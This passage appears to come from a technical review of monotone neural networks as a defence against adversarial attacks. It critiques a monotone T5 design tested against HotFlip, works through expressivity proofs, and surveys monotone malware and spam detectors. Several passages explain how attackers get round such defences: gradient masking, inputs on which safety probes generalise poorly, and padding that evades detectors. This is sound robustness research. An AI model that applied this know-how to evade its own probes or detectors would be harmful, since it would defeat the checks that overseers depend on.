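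Cooper and colleagues state that normalisation and residual connections remain unconstrained, but don't explain how the new update fits around them. Their theorem holds for F as a function of its input vector. If they kept T5's usual arrangement, the theorem doesn't extend to the whole step from one layer's residual stream to the next. They don't claim that the complete model is monotone.

### Do the axes track meaning?

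Preserving the order perfectly helps only if the axes measure what their labels suggest, and probes do not reliably find such axes. *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (2026) points out that a probe can score well by memorising which words go with which label, and that a model may not use a concept that a probe can read from it. In Cooper and colleagues' example pairs, the stronger prompt is always longer, so a probe trained on pairs like these might learn to measure length.

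*How Do Linear Probes Emerge?* (2026) tested whether a model uses the concepts that probes can detect inside it. The researchers trained probes for toxicity, sentiment, reasoning and truthfulness, then traced which internal components fed the probes and which fed the model's output. Disabling components that fed only a probe eliminated the probe's response but hardly ever changed what the model wrote. Disabling components that fed only the output changed the text every time and barely affected the probe.

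*Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection* (2026) cites work by Arditi and colleagues in which a single direction controlled whether a model refused requests. It also cites evidence that probes with high scores on familiar data can generalise unevenly to new data. An attacker would look for inputs on which the probes generalise poorly.

Unlike the models in these studies, the monotone model has feed-forward sublayers that receive only the chosen coordinates, so it is likely to use these axes, whatever they measure. But fine-tuning changes the embeddings and attention while A stays fixed, so a direction that tracked severity beforehand may track something else afterwards. *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?* fitted a new probe at each layer, whereas Cooper and colleagues use the same A in every layer, so a direction that means "severe" in layer two may not mean it in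 layer five.

### The gradient argument

An order-preserving sublayer isn't obviously harder to attack, especially one that can't shrink ordered changes. Cooper and colleagues offer a separate explanation based on the gradients that HotFlip uses to choose token swaps.

Let s = Ah be the semantic coordinates before the update and T(s) = s + g(s) the coordinates after it. For a two-layer g, the table of slopes that shows how each output coordinate responds to each input coordinate is

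J = I + W₂ D W₁

where I is the identity matrix, W₁ and W₂ are the non-negative weight matrices of g, and D is a diagonal matrix holding the slope of the activation function at each hidden unit. Every entry of J is non-negative, so raising one coordinate can't lower another. During an attack, the gradient travels backwards through the sublayer and J multiplies it (in transposed form).

Cooper and colleagues then assume that the activation function saturates, meaning that it flattens out for large inputs. A hidden unit with a large input then has a slope near zero in D and contributes almost nothing to J. Their last lemma is that such a unit stays flat if the semantic coordinates rise further, because non-negative weights can only raise its input. They conclude that parts of the network may stop giving the attacker useful gradients.

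For a single coordinate with g(s) = 2 × sigmoid(3s), the slope of T is 2.5 at s = 0 and about 1.01 at s = 2, where g has saturated and adds almost nothing to the slope. The remaining 1 comes from the h term in the update, which passes the gradient through unchanged however flat g becomes.

The argument has several gaps. A saturated unit contributes nothing to the gradient whatever the sign of the weights around it, so that step applies equally to an ordinary network with the same activation. Non-negative weights matter only because they keep the unit saturated when the coordinates rise. An attacker can choose tokens that lower some coordinates and bring the unit back into its steep region. Cooper and colleagues describe the effect as local and don't claim that it stops all attacks, but they don't report how many units saturate in the trained model.

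Smaller gradients wouldn't necessarily hinder HotFlip either. The attack only compares gradients with one another, so halving every gradient would leave its choices the same. The lemmas don't establish whether saturation makes the output less sensitive to swaps or makes the gradients a poor guide to swaps that still do damage. Researchers call the second case gradient masking, and an attack that doesn't rely on gradients can get around it.

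This whole explanation depends on the activation function, which Cooper and colleagues don't name, and neither their paper nor its public record links to any code. T5's original feed-forward sublayer uses ReLU, which served as the baseline in *GLU Variants Improve Transformer* (2020). ReLU never flattens for positive inputs. If g(s) = 2 × ReLU(3s), the slope of T is 7 at every positive s. With non-negative weights, raising the coordinates can switch ReLU units on but never off, so the slopes in J can never decrease.

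ReLU would also limit g to convex functions, a restriction that Runje and Shankaranarayana (2023) tried to remove in *Constrained Monotonic Neural Networks*. If Cooper and colleagues kept T5's default activation, their saturation lemmas don't apply to the model they tested, and its resistance to HotFlip needs another explanation.

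## What can a monotone network not compute?

Cooper and colleagues defend their constraint partly with a theorem that networks with non-negative weights and suitable non-decreasing activations can approximate any continuous monotone function arbitrarily closely. They conclude that monotonicity "need not limit expressivity", but the theorem covers only monotone functions. It also fails for ReLU, and where it does hold, the network may have to be enormous.

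### Exclusive-or and negation

A monotone network can't compute exclusive-or, which outputs 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1. Raising the second input takes (1, 0) to (1, 1), and the correct output drops from 1 to 0. A monotone function's output at (1, 1) must be at least its output at (1, 0), so it misses one of the two targets by at least 1/2. Extra layers or better training won't help, because this limit applies to every monotone function. The same limit applies to negation, whose output must drop from 1 to 0 when its single input rises from 0 to 1.

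A monotone network cannot compute most functions of 0/1 inputs. Of the 16 functions of two inputs, only six are monotone: the two constants, the two inputs themselves, AND and OR. With four inputs, only 168 of the 65,536 functions are monotone. According to *Learning circuits with few negations* (2014), the monotone functions are exactly those that circuits of AND and OR gates compute.

These counts exaggerate the practical loss, since hardly any of the 65,536 functions would be useful. But interpreting language does require exclusive-or. "Not safe" and "unsafe" both indicate danger, while "not unsafe" doesn't. To tell these apart, a network that receives one number for "not" and another for "un-" has to check whether exactly one of "not" and "un-" is present.

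In Cooper and colleagues' model, the unconstrained attention can supply negated inputs. The limits in this section apply only to wholly monotone networks, so they hold for the monotone network g inside each sublayer but not for the model as a whole. A designer can also get round the limits by allowing a few negations inside the network.

### What ReLU loses

Monotone ReLU networks can compute only convex functions because ReLU is convex. Adding convex functions with non-negative weights gives another convex function, and so does applying ReLU to one. Ordinary networks can also compute non-convex functions because multiplying a convex function by a negative weight makes it concave.

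Mikulincer and Reichman (2024), in *Size and depth of monotone neural networks*, measure the loss of expressive power on the square root, which is monotone but concave. They report that no monotone ReLU network can approximate it on the interval from 0 to 1 with an error below 1/8. To derive this bound, suppose that a convex function N stays within e of √x on the whole interval.

1. At the two ends, N(0) ≤ e and N(1) ≤ 1 + e.
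2. A convex graph never rises above the straight line between two of its points. The point 1/4 is a quarter of the way from 0 to 1, so N(1/4) ≤ ¾N(0) + ¼N(1) ≤ 1/4 + e.
3. The square root of 1/4 is 1/2, so N(1/4) ≥ 1/2 − e.

Together these give 1/2 − e ≤ 1/4 + e, so e is at least 1/8. The straight line x + 1/8 has exactly this error, so no monotone ReLU network, however large, can approximate the square root better than this line does.

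Monotone ReLU networks can't represent every monotone convex function either. *On the depth of monotone ReLU neural networks and ICNNs* (Bakaev, Brunck and colleagues, 2025) proves that these networks can't compute the maximum of two numbers or even approximate it closely. This is because the slopes of a monotone ReLU network never fall as its inputs rise, but the slopes of the maximum can. At x₁ = 0.5 and x₂ = 0.3, the maximum equals x₁, so its slope with respect to x₁ is 1. If x₂ rises to 0.8, the maximum equals x₂ and that slope falls to 0.

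The corners of the unit square show how large the error must be. Because slopes can't fall, raising x₂ from 0 to 1 must add at least as much to the output F when x₁ is 1 as when x₁ is 0:

F(1, 1) − F(1, 0) ≥ F(0, 1) − F(0, 0)

For the true maximum, the left side is 0 and the right side is 1. If F is within e of the maximum at all four corners, the left side is at most 2e and the right side is at least 1 − 2e. The inequality then requires 2e ≥ 1 − 2e, so e is at least 1/4. Bakaev and colleagues prove that the average error over the square also stays above a fixed positive amount, so the error isn't confined to a few points.

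At those corners the maximum is OR, so a monotone ReLU network cannot compute OR. It can compute AND, as ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1). The monotone circuits that inspired Cooper and colleagues have both gates. The loss is smaller if the designer only needs to know whether the output exceeds a threshold, because x₁ + x₂ exceeds 0.5 exactly when at least one input is 1, but transformer layers pass on the numbers themselves.

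If Cooper and colleagues kept T5's ReLU, g has these limits too. Other activations avoid them, including the alternating ones that Sartor and colleagues propose.

Nobody has a complete description of what monotone ReLU networks can compute. Bakaev and colleagues show that any function such a network computes must be monotone and convex, with slopes that never fall. These conditions are also sufficient for piecewise linear functions of two inputs that scale with their input (doubling both inputs doubles the output). They are not sufficient for three or more inputs, and Bakaev and colleagues construct a function that meets all the conditions but that no monotone ReLU network of any size can compute.

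### How many layers does it take?

A threshold unit outputs 1 when the weighted sum of its inputs reaches a set level, and 0 otherwise. Monotone networks of threshold units can compute non-convex functions, but they need more layers than ordinary networks. An unrestricted network with one hidden layer of threshold units can fit any finite set of labelled points, but a monotone network with one hidden layer sometimes can't fit a set that some monotone function fits perfectly.

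In Mikulincer and Reichman's example, the target is 0 at (2, 0), 0 at (0, 2) and 1 at (1, 1). The monotone function min(x₁, x₂) fits all three points. A two-layer monotone network, with one hidden layer of threshold units and an output that adds them up with non-negative weights, cannot fit them. A hidden unit with weights w₁ and w₂ and level b is on at (1, 1) when w₁ + w₂ ≥ b. If w₁ is the larger weight, then 2w₁ ≥ w₁ + w₂ ≥ b, so the unit is also on at (2, 0). If w₂ is larger, the unit is also on at (0, 2). Every unit that contributes to the output at (1, 1) therefore contributes the same amount at (2, 0) or (0, 2). If the network outputs 1 at (1, 1), its outputs at the other two points sum to at least 1, so at least one of them is 1/2 or more when both should be 0.

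This argument has a gap. Mikulincer and Reichman assume that the output layer adds no constant offset and say that including one is straightforward. With an offset of −1, however, two hidden units can fit the three points. One switches on when x₁ reaches 1 and the other when x₂ reaches 1. At (2, 0) and (0, 2) only one unit is on, so the output is 1 − 1 = 0, while at (1, 1) both are on, so the output is 2 − 1 = 1.

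Adding a fourth point, (0, 0) with target 0, fixes the example. With non-negative weights, any unit that is on at (0, 0) is on at all four points, so it only adds a constant. Since the target at (0, 0) is 0, these constants and the offset must cancel. The remaining units then have to fit the other three points without an offset, which is impossible by the original argument.

The problem also arises with sigmoid units. Mikulincer and Reichman cite Daniels and Velikova, who found a monotone function of two inputs that two-layer sigmoid networks with non-negative weights can't approximate to within 1/8.

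Four layers are enough for any monotone set of points, meaning one where a higher input never has a lower target. Mikulincer and Reichman build the network directly from the data:

1. The first hidden layer compares the input x with every data point, one coordinate at a time. Each unit is on if x is at least as high as the point on that coordinate.
2. The second hidden layer has one unit per data point, which is on if x is at least as high as the point on every coordinate. This is an AND.
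3. The third hidden layer ranks the points by target. Its unit for a given rank is on if x has passed any point of that rank or higher. This is an OR.
4. The output layer adds up the steps from each target to the next. The steps are never negative, because the points are in order.

To approximate a continuous monotone function, Mikulincer and Reichman place the data points on a fine grid. Any input lies in a small cell of the grid, and both the network and the true function stay between their values at the cell's lowest and highest corners. Making the cells smaller brings the two arbitrarily close. Four layers are therefore enough to approximate any continuous monotone function, and they leave open whether three would be enough.

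The grid makes the network very large. If the function has Lipschitz constant L and d inputs, each between 0 and 1, an error of at most ε takes

(d + 2)(L√d / ε)^d

units. With L = 1 and ε = 0.1, that is 800 units for two inputs and about 10¹⁶ for ten. For one smooth function of two inputs, Mikulincer and Reichman measured a worst error of 0.0578 on a grid with about 100 steps per side, almost exactly the 0.0581 that their formula predicts. That network has about 40,000 units. Unrestricted networks also need exponentially many units for the hardest functions with a given Lipschitz constant, so most of this growth comes from the number of inputs, not from monotonicity.

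Monotonicity itself can increase the number of units a network needs to fit a list of points. Suppose there are 1,000 points, each higher than the last, with 1,000 different targets. As the input moves up the list, a threshold unit with non-negative weights can switch on but never off, so every new target needs at least one new unit in the first layer, or about 1,000 in total. In an unrestricted network, the number of units grows only with the square root of the number of points, as long as the points aren't too close together. The theorem concerns fitting every point exactly, and a monotone network that only had to follow the general trend could use fewer units.

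These constructions show that suitable weights exist, but not that training would find them. Mikulincer and Reichman did not study gradient descent. The gradient of a threshold unit is zero wherever it is defined, so ordinary training can't adjust the unit's weights.

### Depth in ReLU networks

Even when a monotone ReLU network can compute a function exactly, it may need many layers. Bakaev and colleagues define m₁ = ReLU(x₁) and, for larger n,

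mₙ = ReLU(xₙ + mₙ₋₁)

The function behaves like the length of a queue. Each input is arrivals minus departures in one minute, and the length can't go below zero. With inputs 3, −5 and 2, the queue has length 3, then 0, then 2.

A monotone ReLU network can compute mₙ with n hidden layers by following the definition. Bakaev and colleagues proved that it needs at least n, so a monotone network needs 512 hidden layers to compute a queue over 512 minutes. An unrestricted network needs only two, because *Two ReLU Layers is All You Need* (Brunck, Hertrich and colleagues, 2026) proved that two hidden layers can exactly reproduce any ReLU network.

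This comparison covers only depth. The deep monotone network for mₙ has n units, one per layer, whereas two-layer networks can be huge. One of Brunck and colleagues' constructions for the maximum of n numbers starts with n! × 2ⁿ⁻² terms, or about 930 million for ten numbers. Both theorems also concern exact equality on every possible input, so the depth theorem doesn't rule out a shallower monotone network that approximates mₙ well enough in practice.

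Bakaev and colleagues also studied input-convex networks, which allow negative weights only on the raw inputs. These networks can compute every convex piecewise linear function, including the maximum, which monotone ReLU networks can't compute, but they may need many layers. Computing the maximum of n numbers takes exactly n − 1 hidden layers, compared with at most two in an unrestricted network.

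### The exponential gap

In their second main theorem, Mikulincer and Reichman prove that there is a monotone function of d inputs that an unrestricted threshold network can approximate to any fixed accuracy with a number of units polynomial in d. A monotone threshold network needs exponentially many units to stay within 1/2 of that function everywhere. The function is monotone, so the monotone network needs the extra units only because it cannot use negative weights.

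The proof rests on work on circuits from the 1980s. Suppose there are n jobs and n workers, each with a list of jobs they can do. A perfect matching gives every worker a different job from their list. Whether one exists is a monotone function of the lists, because adding a job to a list can't eliminate an existing matching. Circuits with AND, OR and NOT gates can compute this function using a number of gates polynomial in n.

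In 1985 Alexander Razborov proved that circuits without NOT gates need at least n^(c log n) gates, for some constant c, to decide whether n workers can each be assigned a different job they can do. This grows faster than any polynomial. A familiar algorithm for finding an assignment suggests why NOT is useful. It makes a provisional assignment, then looks for workers who are still free and rearranges the pairs. A monotone circuit can't compute whether a worker is still free, because a longer list of jobs can change the answer from yes to no.

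That is only an intuition. The proof in *Monotone Circuit Complexity of Matching* (Cavalar, Göös and colleagues, 2025) replaces the circuit, gate by gate, with a short list of partial assignments. The replacement answers yes if the workers' lists permit any of these partial assignments. Each step adds few errors, so a small monotone circuit for matching would lead to an accurate short list.

No short list is accurate, however. To show this, we test the list on an equal mix of two kinds of input. In the first, each worker can do exactly one job and no two workers can do the same job, so the right answer is yes. In the second, the workers and jobs are split into two groups, each with an odd number of members, and workers can do only the jobs in their own group. An odd group can't be fully paired off, so the right answer is no. Any short list does barely better than random guessing on this mix,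 so the circuit must have been large.

Tardos (1987), in *The Gap Between Monotone and Non-Monotone Circuit Complexity is Exponential*, widened the gap with a different function. A clique in a graph is a set of points that are all connected to one another. The chromatic number is the fewest colours needed to colour the points so that connected points always differ. It is at least the size of the largest clique, because all the points of a clique need different colours. Tardos observed that Razborov's argument about cliques, which Alon and Boppana had strengthened, applies to any monotone function whose value lies between the size of the largest clique and the chromatic number, so all such functions need exponentially large monotone circuits.

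Computing either number exactly is hard, but László Lovász had found a quantity between them that can be approximated in polynomial time. The approximation might not be monotone, so Tardos added a small correction based on the number of connections. The resulting function is monotone and has polynomial-size circuits, but any circuit that computes it without NOT gates must be exponentially large.

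Mikulincer and Reichman extend this result from circuits, whose inputs are 0 or 1, to neural networks whose inputs can be any number from 0 to 1. They treat each input as the probability that two points are connected, and define the output as the average value of Tardos's function over random graphs with those probabilities. The same rule turns OR into x + y − xy. The extended version of Tardos's function is still monotone.

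If a small monotone threshold network stayed within 1/2 of this function, rounding its output to the nearest whole number would give Tardos's function exactly on 0/1 inputs. A modest number of AND and OR gates can reproduce each threshold unit with non-negative weights, so the network could be converted into a small monotone circuit for Tardos's function, and no such circuit exists. An unrestricted network can stay small by evaluating the function with an ordinary circuit on many sampled graphs and averaging the results. Mikulincer and Reichman prove that one fixed set of random numbers works for every input, so the network doesn't have to generate any.

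### How far the size results reach

The theorem requires the network to be close to the target function at every input. A small monotone network might still do well on average, and language models are trained and scored on averages. Mikulincer and Reichman leave open whether the gap remains under squared error.

The bounds also describe how the number of gates grows with input size, and they can be weak at ordinary sizes. Cavalar and colleagues improved Razborov's bound for matching to roughly 2 raised to the cube root of n. Ignoring lower-order terms, this is about 1,000 gates for 1,000 workers, far fewer than the million entries in their lists of jobs. For a million workers, it is about 10³⁰ gates.

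Changing the activation function doesn't remove the gap. Jukna (1999) proved in *Combinatorics of Monotone Computations* that functions of Tardos's type need exponentially many gates even if each gate can be any non-decreasing function of a few real numbers. Adding two weighted inputs is such a function, as are ReLU and the sigmoid, so the bound also applies to monotone networks built from them that must give the right answer on all 0/1 inputs.

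For some monotone functions, though, NOT gates reduce circuit size very little. A slice function outputs 0 when fewer than k of its inputs are on and 1 when more than k are on, so its output can vary only when exactly k are on. In that case, an input is off exactly when at least k of the others are on, which is a monotone condition. A circuit can test this condition instead of using a NOT gate, which adds a modest number of gates. Jukna points out that for some slice functions, monotone circuits with real-valued gates are even exponentially smaller than ordinary circuits with NOT.

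The newest result, from *Tropical Circuits with Scalar Multiplication Gates* (Hertrich and Stargalla, 2026), concerns maxout networks, which are closer to those in use. Each maxout unit outputs the largest of several weighted sums, so it can compute the maximum, which monotone ReLU networks cannot. The task is to find the total weight of the best set of one-way roads that connects n towns to a root town without any loops. Unrestricted maxout networks can do this with a number of units proportional to n³, whereas monotone and input-convex ones need exponentially many.

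Hertrich and Stargalla require exact answers, though they note that approximate ones are often enough in practice. They prove the full gap only for this one task. For matching, they show that monotone maxout networks need exponential size, but nobody knows whether unrestricted ones can solve it in polynomial size. They leave open whether such gaps are rare or common, and which features of a function make it hard for a monotone network.

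## Can a partial constraint keep the expressive power and still protect?

Monotone networks lose expressive power for two reasons. First, ReLU limits them to convex functions, which a designer can fix by changing the activation or the sign of the weights. Second, monotonicity itself rules out negation and exclusive-or. A network can recover these only if the output of some part of it can fall when an input rises, and an attacker may be able to exploit that part.

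### Getting past ReLU

Sartor and colleagues pair ReLU with its mirror image, ReLU′(x) = −ReLU(−x), which replaces every positive number with zero and leaves negative numbers alone. ReLU is flat for negative inputs and ReLU′ is flat for positive ones. Neither ever decreases, so a network with non-negative weights can use both and stay monotone. Nesting them gives

ReLU(ReLU′(αx) + 1)

where α is a positive weight. With α = 10, an input of 0.3 gives 1, because the inner function returns 0. An input of −0.3 gives 0, because the inner function returns −3 and the outer one replaces the resulting −2 with zero. In between, the output climbs from 0 to 1 over a stretch only 0.1 wide. A larger α makes the climb steeper, so two layers can imitate an on-off threshold unit as closely as the designer likes.

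Mikulincer and Reichman's proof for threshold units then carries over, but replacing each layer with two would double the hidden layers from three to six. Sartor and colleagues prove directly that three hidden layers are still enough for any non-decreasing activations that flatten out on alternating sides.

Making every weight zero or negative has the same effect, as the function 1 − ReLU(1 − x₁ − x₂) illustrates. Both layers have weights of −1, and the two reversals cancel, so the output never falls when an input rises. The output is 0 at (0, 0) and 1 at the other three corners of the unit square, so the function computes OR, which no ReLU network with non-negative weights can do. Sartor and colleagues prove that four layers of non-positive weights with ReLU can approximate every monotone function. A T5 feed-forward sublayer has only two layers of weights, so on its own it would compute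 only concave functions instead of only convex ones, though a stack of sublayers could combine convex and concave functions.

These networks can be hard to train. If the offsets start at zero, a ReLU network with non-positive weights may not learn at all. Positive inputs give zero after the first layer, negative inputs give zero after the second, and the gradient disappears in both cases. Sartor and colleagues therefore let the weights take either sign and use the sign to choose the activation:

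output = W⁺ReLU(x) + W⁻ReLU(−x) + b

Here W⁺ keeps the positive weights and W⁻ the negative ones, with zeros elsewhere. A weight of 2 contributes 2 × ReLU(x), which stays flat until x reaches zero and then rises. A weight of −2 contributes −2 × ReLU(−x), which rises until x reaches zero and then stays flat. Either way, the output never falls as x increases. Ordinary gradient descent can move a weight through zero.

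At random initialisation, networks with non-negative weights and sigmoids had an average gradient of about 0.002 with 4 hidden layers and 0.001 with 10, which makes learning slow. With non-negative weights and ReLU, the average gradient exploded from 3.5 to 3,311. With the switching design, it rose from 0.01 to 1.26. That range is workable, but it is still a hundredfold increase over six layers, and large language models have many more layers. On a small test function, x + cos x, the switching design learned faster than the other monotone networks and almost caught up with an unconstrained one when the layers were wide.

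Sartor and colleagues also tested the design on five standard datasets, in which only some of the inputs have to be monotone:

| Prediction | Monotone inputs | Non-negative weights with sigmoid | Switching design |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reoffending (accuracy) | 4 of 13 | 69.3% | 69.5% |
| Loan default (accuracy) | 5 of 28 | 65.2% | 65.4% |
| Heart disease (accuracy) | 2 of 13 | 89% | 94% |
| Blog comments (error) | 8 of 280 | 0.154 | 0.149 |
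| Car fuel economy (squared error) | 3 of 7 | 10.31 | 7.34 |

The switching design matched or beat every other monotone method tested. The comparison didn't include an ordinary unconstrained neural network, however, so these results can't show how much expressive power a model loses by being monotone.

### Constraining only some inputs

A bank may know that a higher debt should never lower the predicted risk of default, and have no such view about most other facts in the application. Nolte, Kitouni and Williams (2023), in *Expressive Monotonic Neural Networks*, guarantee monotonicity for chosen inputs only:

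f(x) = g(x) + λ × (sum of the chosen inputs)

The network g can have weights of either sign, but its structure ensures that raising one input by 1 never changes its output by more than λ. Suppose λ is 1 and g falls by 0.7 when debt rises by 1. The added term rises by 1, so f still rises by 0.3. Raising an input outside the sum can either raise or lower f.

This freedom is incomplete because the limit on g's sensitivity applies to all inputs, including those that don't have to be monotone. The designer can raise λ if the limit is too tight. Nolte and colleagues also had to replace ReLU with an activation that sorts numbers within small groups, because ReLU networks under this kind of limit can't fit even simple functions such as |x|.

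The LHCb experiment at CERN uses the design to choose which particle collisions to record from a stream of about 40 terabits per second. Physicists there want to keep particles that travel unusually far before decaying. An ordinary network rejected some of them because extreme distances in its training data were often errors. In the monotone network, a longer distance can only raise the score.

On the reoffending data, Nolte and colleagues' network reached 69.3 percent accuracy with 37 parameters, almost the same as Sartor and colleagues' best result. A task that needs so few parameters barely tests expressive power. In a harder test, their sensitivity-limited network perfectly memorised the randomly shuffled labels of the CIFAR-100 photographs, which shows that it can represent very irregular functions of inputs that don't have to be monotone.

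Nolte and colleagues add all the chosen inputs to the output, whereas a transformer's existing residual connections add each number in the vector only to itself. Those connections could make up for a coordinate that slightly lowers itself, but they could not stop "severity" from lowering "restrictiveness", which is the kind of reversal that Cooper and colleagues want to prevent.

### Splitting a function into two rising parts

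A monotone network can preserve the information needed for a non-monotone task if a later component can subtract. For example, exclusive-or equals OR minus AND, both of which are monotone.

Krasnov, Bertalanič and Fortuna (2026), in *Monotonic Kolmogorov-Arnold Networks*, turn this idea into a theorem about how many outputs a monotone network needs. Suppose an ordinary network turns each data point into N numbers, and points of the same kind end up together in a ball separate from the others. Then some monotone function can keep the same grouping with at most 2N numbers. The proof splits each non-monotone output into a rising part and a falling part. Between −1 and 1, for instance, x² equals (x² + 2x) − 2x. Both x² + 2x and 2x rise with x, so the monotone function outputs those two in place of x².

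Krasnov and colleagues conclude that a nearest-neighbour classifier should work about as well on the doubled outputs, and they report that tests on four datasets support the factor of two. Their theorem doesn't guarantee that the classifier will work, because it lets the groups become stretched ellipsoids, and such a classifier normally measures straight-line distance. In the x² example, 1 and −1 have the same square, but their doubled outputs, (3, 2) and (−1, −2), are 5.7 apart. The output for 0.5, which has a different square, is only 2.0 from the output for 1. The next stage has to subtract the second number from the first to recover the square that 1 and −1 share. The theorem also covers only the number of outputs, and the network that computes them might have to be very large.

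### How few negations are enough?

Circuit theory gives a precise answer for functions of 0/1 inputs. In the late 1950s Andrey Markov proved that circuits of AND and OR gates need at most log₂(n + 1) NOT gates, rounded up, to compute any function of n inputs. Ten NOT gates are enough for 512 inputs, and 20 for a million.

The trick is to negate facts about how many inputs are on, instead of negating the inputs one by one. With three inputs, two NOT gates can supply all three negated inputs:

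1. AND and OR gates work out whether at least two inputs are on. The first NOT gate reverses this, so it outputs 1 when at most one input is on.
2. With that result, AND and OR gates can work out whether exactly one or all three are on. The second NOT gate reverses this, so it outputs 1 when none or two are on.
3. Now x₁ is off in exactly three cases: both NOT gates output 1; the first outputs 1 and x₂ or x₃ is on; or the second outputs 1 and both x₂ and x₃ are on.

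The same two gates work for x₂ and x₃. With more inputs, each NOT gate handles one binary digit of the count, so the number of NOT gates grows logarithmically with the number of inputs.

In the 1970s Michael Fischer showed that using so few NOT gates doesn't make the circuit much larger. Any circuit can be rearranged to negate only its inputs, which at most roughly doubles the number of gates. A counting block like the one above then supplies the negated inputs, and its size grows only polynomially with n. The tasks that need exponentially many gates without NOT therefore need only polynomially many with a few NOT gates.

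For networks that compute maxima, one subtraction is enough. The reason is the identity

max(a − b, c − d) = max(a + d, c + b) − (b + d)

The identity moves a subtraction from before the maximum to after it, so applying it unit by unit moves every subtraction to the end of the network. A single monotone network needs exponential size to solve Hertrich and Stargalla's road-planning task, but two monotone networks of polynomial size can solve it with one subtraction between their outputs. However, the two outputs may be very large, and a computer loses precision when it subtracts very large numbers that are nearly equal.

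These results make it plausible that unconstrained attention restores much of the expressive power that Cooper and colleagues' monotone sublayers lose. A circuit needs only a few reversals in the right places, and attention can make many in every layer.

The two theorems don't prove that a partly constrained transformer keeps its expressive power. Fischer's construction can use as many steps as it needs between one NOT gate and the next, whereas T5-small has only a dozen layers. Attention mixes tokens by averaging them, so it can't be placed wherever a circuit needs a NOT gate. Cooper and colleagues' sublayers can read the hidden state only through the chosen semantic axes, and extra negations elsewhere don't let them read more of it. Both theorems also leave open whether training would find suitable weights.

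### What the free parts undo

The freedom that restores expressive power can also make the guarantee meaningless. Suppose a monotone network receives both x and −x as inputs. Raising x lowers −x, so no input pair is higher than another and the network has no order to preserve. Mikulincer and Reichman's four-layer construction could then fit any list of distinct points, including exclusive-or. Every weight would still be non-negative, but the network would not have to be monotone in x. An attention layer that wrote a negated copy of some coordinates into unused ones would have the same effect on those coordinates.

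The output stage can undo the constraint too. A language model turns its final scores into probabilities with a function called softmax, which depends only on the differences between scores, so adding 5 to every score leaves the probabilities unchanged. A designer could therefore make any final layer non-negative without changing the probabilities, by adding a large enough constant to all the weights leaving each hidden unit. Fleshman, Raff and colleagues (2018), in *Non-Negative Networks Against Adversarial Attacks*, dropped softmax from their image classifiers for this reason. Even if a language model's final scores were monotone, its probabilities would not be, because raising one token's score lowers the probability of every other token.

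The more the unconstrained parts of a model can undo a partial constraint, the less the constraint guarantees. The constraint can still give a guarantee if those parts can't undo its effect on the changes an attacker can make.

### Malware detectors, where the guarantee holds

Malware detection fits this condition unusually well. Many detectors classify a program from a list of features, such as the permissions it requests and the functions it calls. An attacker can easily pad a malicious program with harmless code, but removing the malicious code is much harder because the program has to keep working. If adding features can never lower the detector's score, padding can't help the program evade detection.

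In *Adversarially Robust Malware Detection Using Monotonic Classification*, Incer, Theodorides and colleagues (2018) trained and tested a monotonic malware detector on more than a million programs. It caught 62 percent of malware while wrongly flagging 1 percent of harmless programs. Its detection rate was about 13 percent lower than that of an ordinary classifier with unrestricted features.

Fleshman and colleagues got similar protection from networks with non-negative weights, and also tried the idea on spam. Their attackers knew the weights of every model and could add any content they liked:

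| Detector | Attack success, ordinary | Attack success, non-negative | Accuracy, ordinary | Accuracy, non-negative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Malware, raw bytes | 95.4% | 0.6% | 94.1% | 89.4% |
| Malware, six-byte sequences | 100% | 0% | 95.5% | 91.1% |
| Spam, 2006 emails | 100% | 0% | 96.5% | 82.6% |
| Spam, 2007 emails | 100% | 0% | 99.7% | 93.6% |

The ordinary spam filters were very easy to beat. Seven well-chosen words got every 2006 spam message through, and four were enough for 2007.

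Most of the lost accuracy came from missed malware. The share of malware that the raw-byte detector caught fell from 97.2 to 88.8 percent. A monotone detector can't count signs of harmlessness as evidence, so a mildly suspicious program with many reassuring features gets the same score as one with none. Security companies often accept missed malware more readily than false alarms, but a drop of eight points is large. *Defending Malware Classification Networks Against Adversarial Perturbations with Non-Negative Weight Restrictions* (Kouzemtchenko, 2018) started from a fully constrained network and then relaxed the constraint to regain accuracy, but relaxing it can also weaken the protection.

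Microsoft avoided the choice in late 2018 by adding monotone models to its Defender antivirus service alongside the ordinary ones. The monotone models catch less malware overall, but they catch some that the others miss, such as ransomware carrying a trusted company's digital signature. One of the monotone models was the only model to block malware on an average of 200,000 devices a month.

The combined system keeps the guarantee if one alarm from a monotone model is enough to block a file, because padding can't remove that alarm. Microsoft feeds the models' results into a further classifier. If that classifier lets a benign score from an ordinary model outweigh the alarm, padding can again help an attacker evade detection.

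### Where the guarantee leaks

In theory, appending content to a malicious file should never have got it past Fleshman and colleagues' raw-byte detector, but 0.6 percent of the padded files did get through. The detector fills up short files with a special symbol, which it had learned to treat as slightly suspicious, probably because malicious files in the training data tended to be shorter. The appended content replaced some of these symbols instead of simply adding to the network's input, and this lowered the score. Random bytes worked as well as carefully chosen ones.

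Fleshman and colleagues proposed setting the padding symbol's vector to zero in the embedding layer, the table that gives each byte value a vector. *Mal2GCN* (2021) reports that other researchers later evaded the non-negative detector by appending content, and attributes the weakness to this layer. Bytes have no natural order from harmless to malicious, so replacing one with another can raise some numbers in the vector and lower others, even if every number in the table is non-negative. Language models also start with this kind of table.

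A monotone constraint can make a malware detector easier to evade when attackers can lower some of its inputs. *Certifiably robust malware detectors by design* (Gimenez, Sivaprasad and Fritz, 2025) reports an experiment on a popular set of several thousand features that includes the proportion of each byte value in a file. Adding text to a file lowers the proportions of the byte values that the text doesn't contain. On these features, a monotone network was less accurate than an ordinary network and resisted attacks on 71.5 percent of malware samples, compared with 82 percent for the ordinary one.

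They then picked 40 features that are hard for an attacker to lower, such as the number of sections in the program. With these features, both the monotone network and the ordinary one resisted every attack. The choice of features had already provided robustness in practice, so the constraint added only a proof of it, and it made detection much less accurate. The monotone network scored a randomly chosen malicious file higher than a randomly chosen harmless one only 69 percent of the time, compared with 89.9 percent for the ordinary network.

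Gimenez and colleagues also prove that every robust detector is a monotone detector on some set of features. Those features can be as trivial as the detector's own score, so the theorem isn't a strong argument for monotone designs and doesn't help anyone find useful features. Their practical method learns features from about a thousand examples of attacks. For instance, if attackers replace one system call with an equivalent one, the method can learn to count the two together. The learned features raised the monotone network's robustness to 96 percent and its ranking accuracy to 93 percent, slightly above the ordinary network's 91.6. The protection then depends on the attacks in the training data, as in adversarial training.

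### A free part that can't undo the constraint

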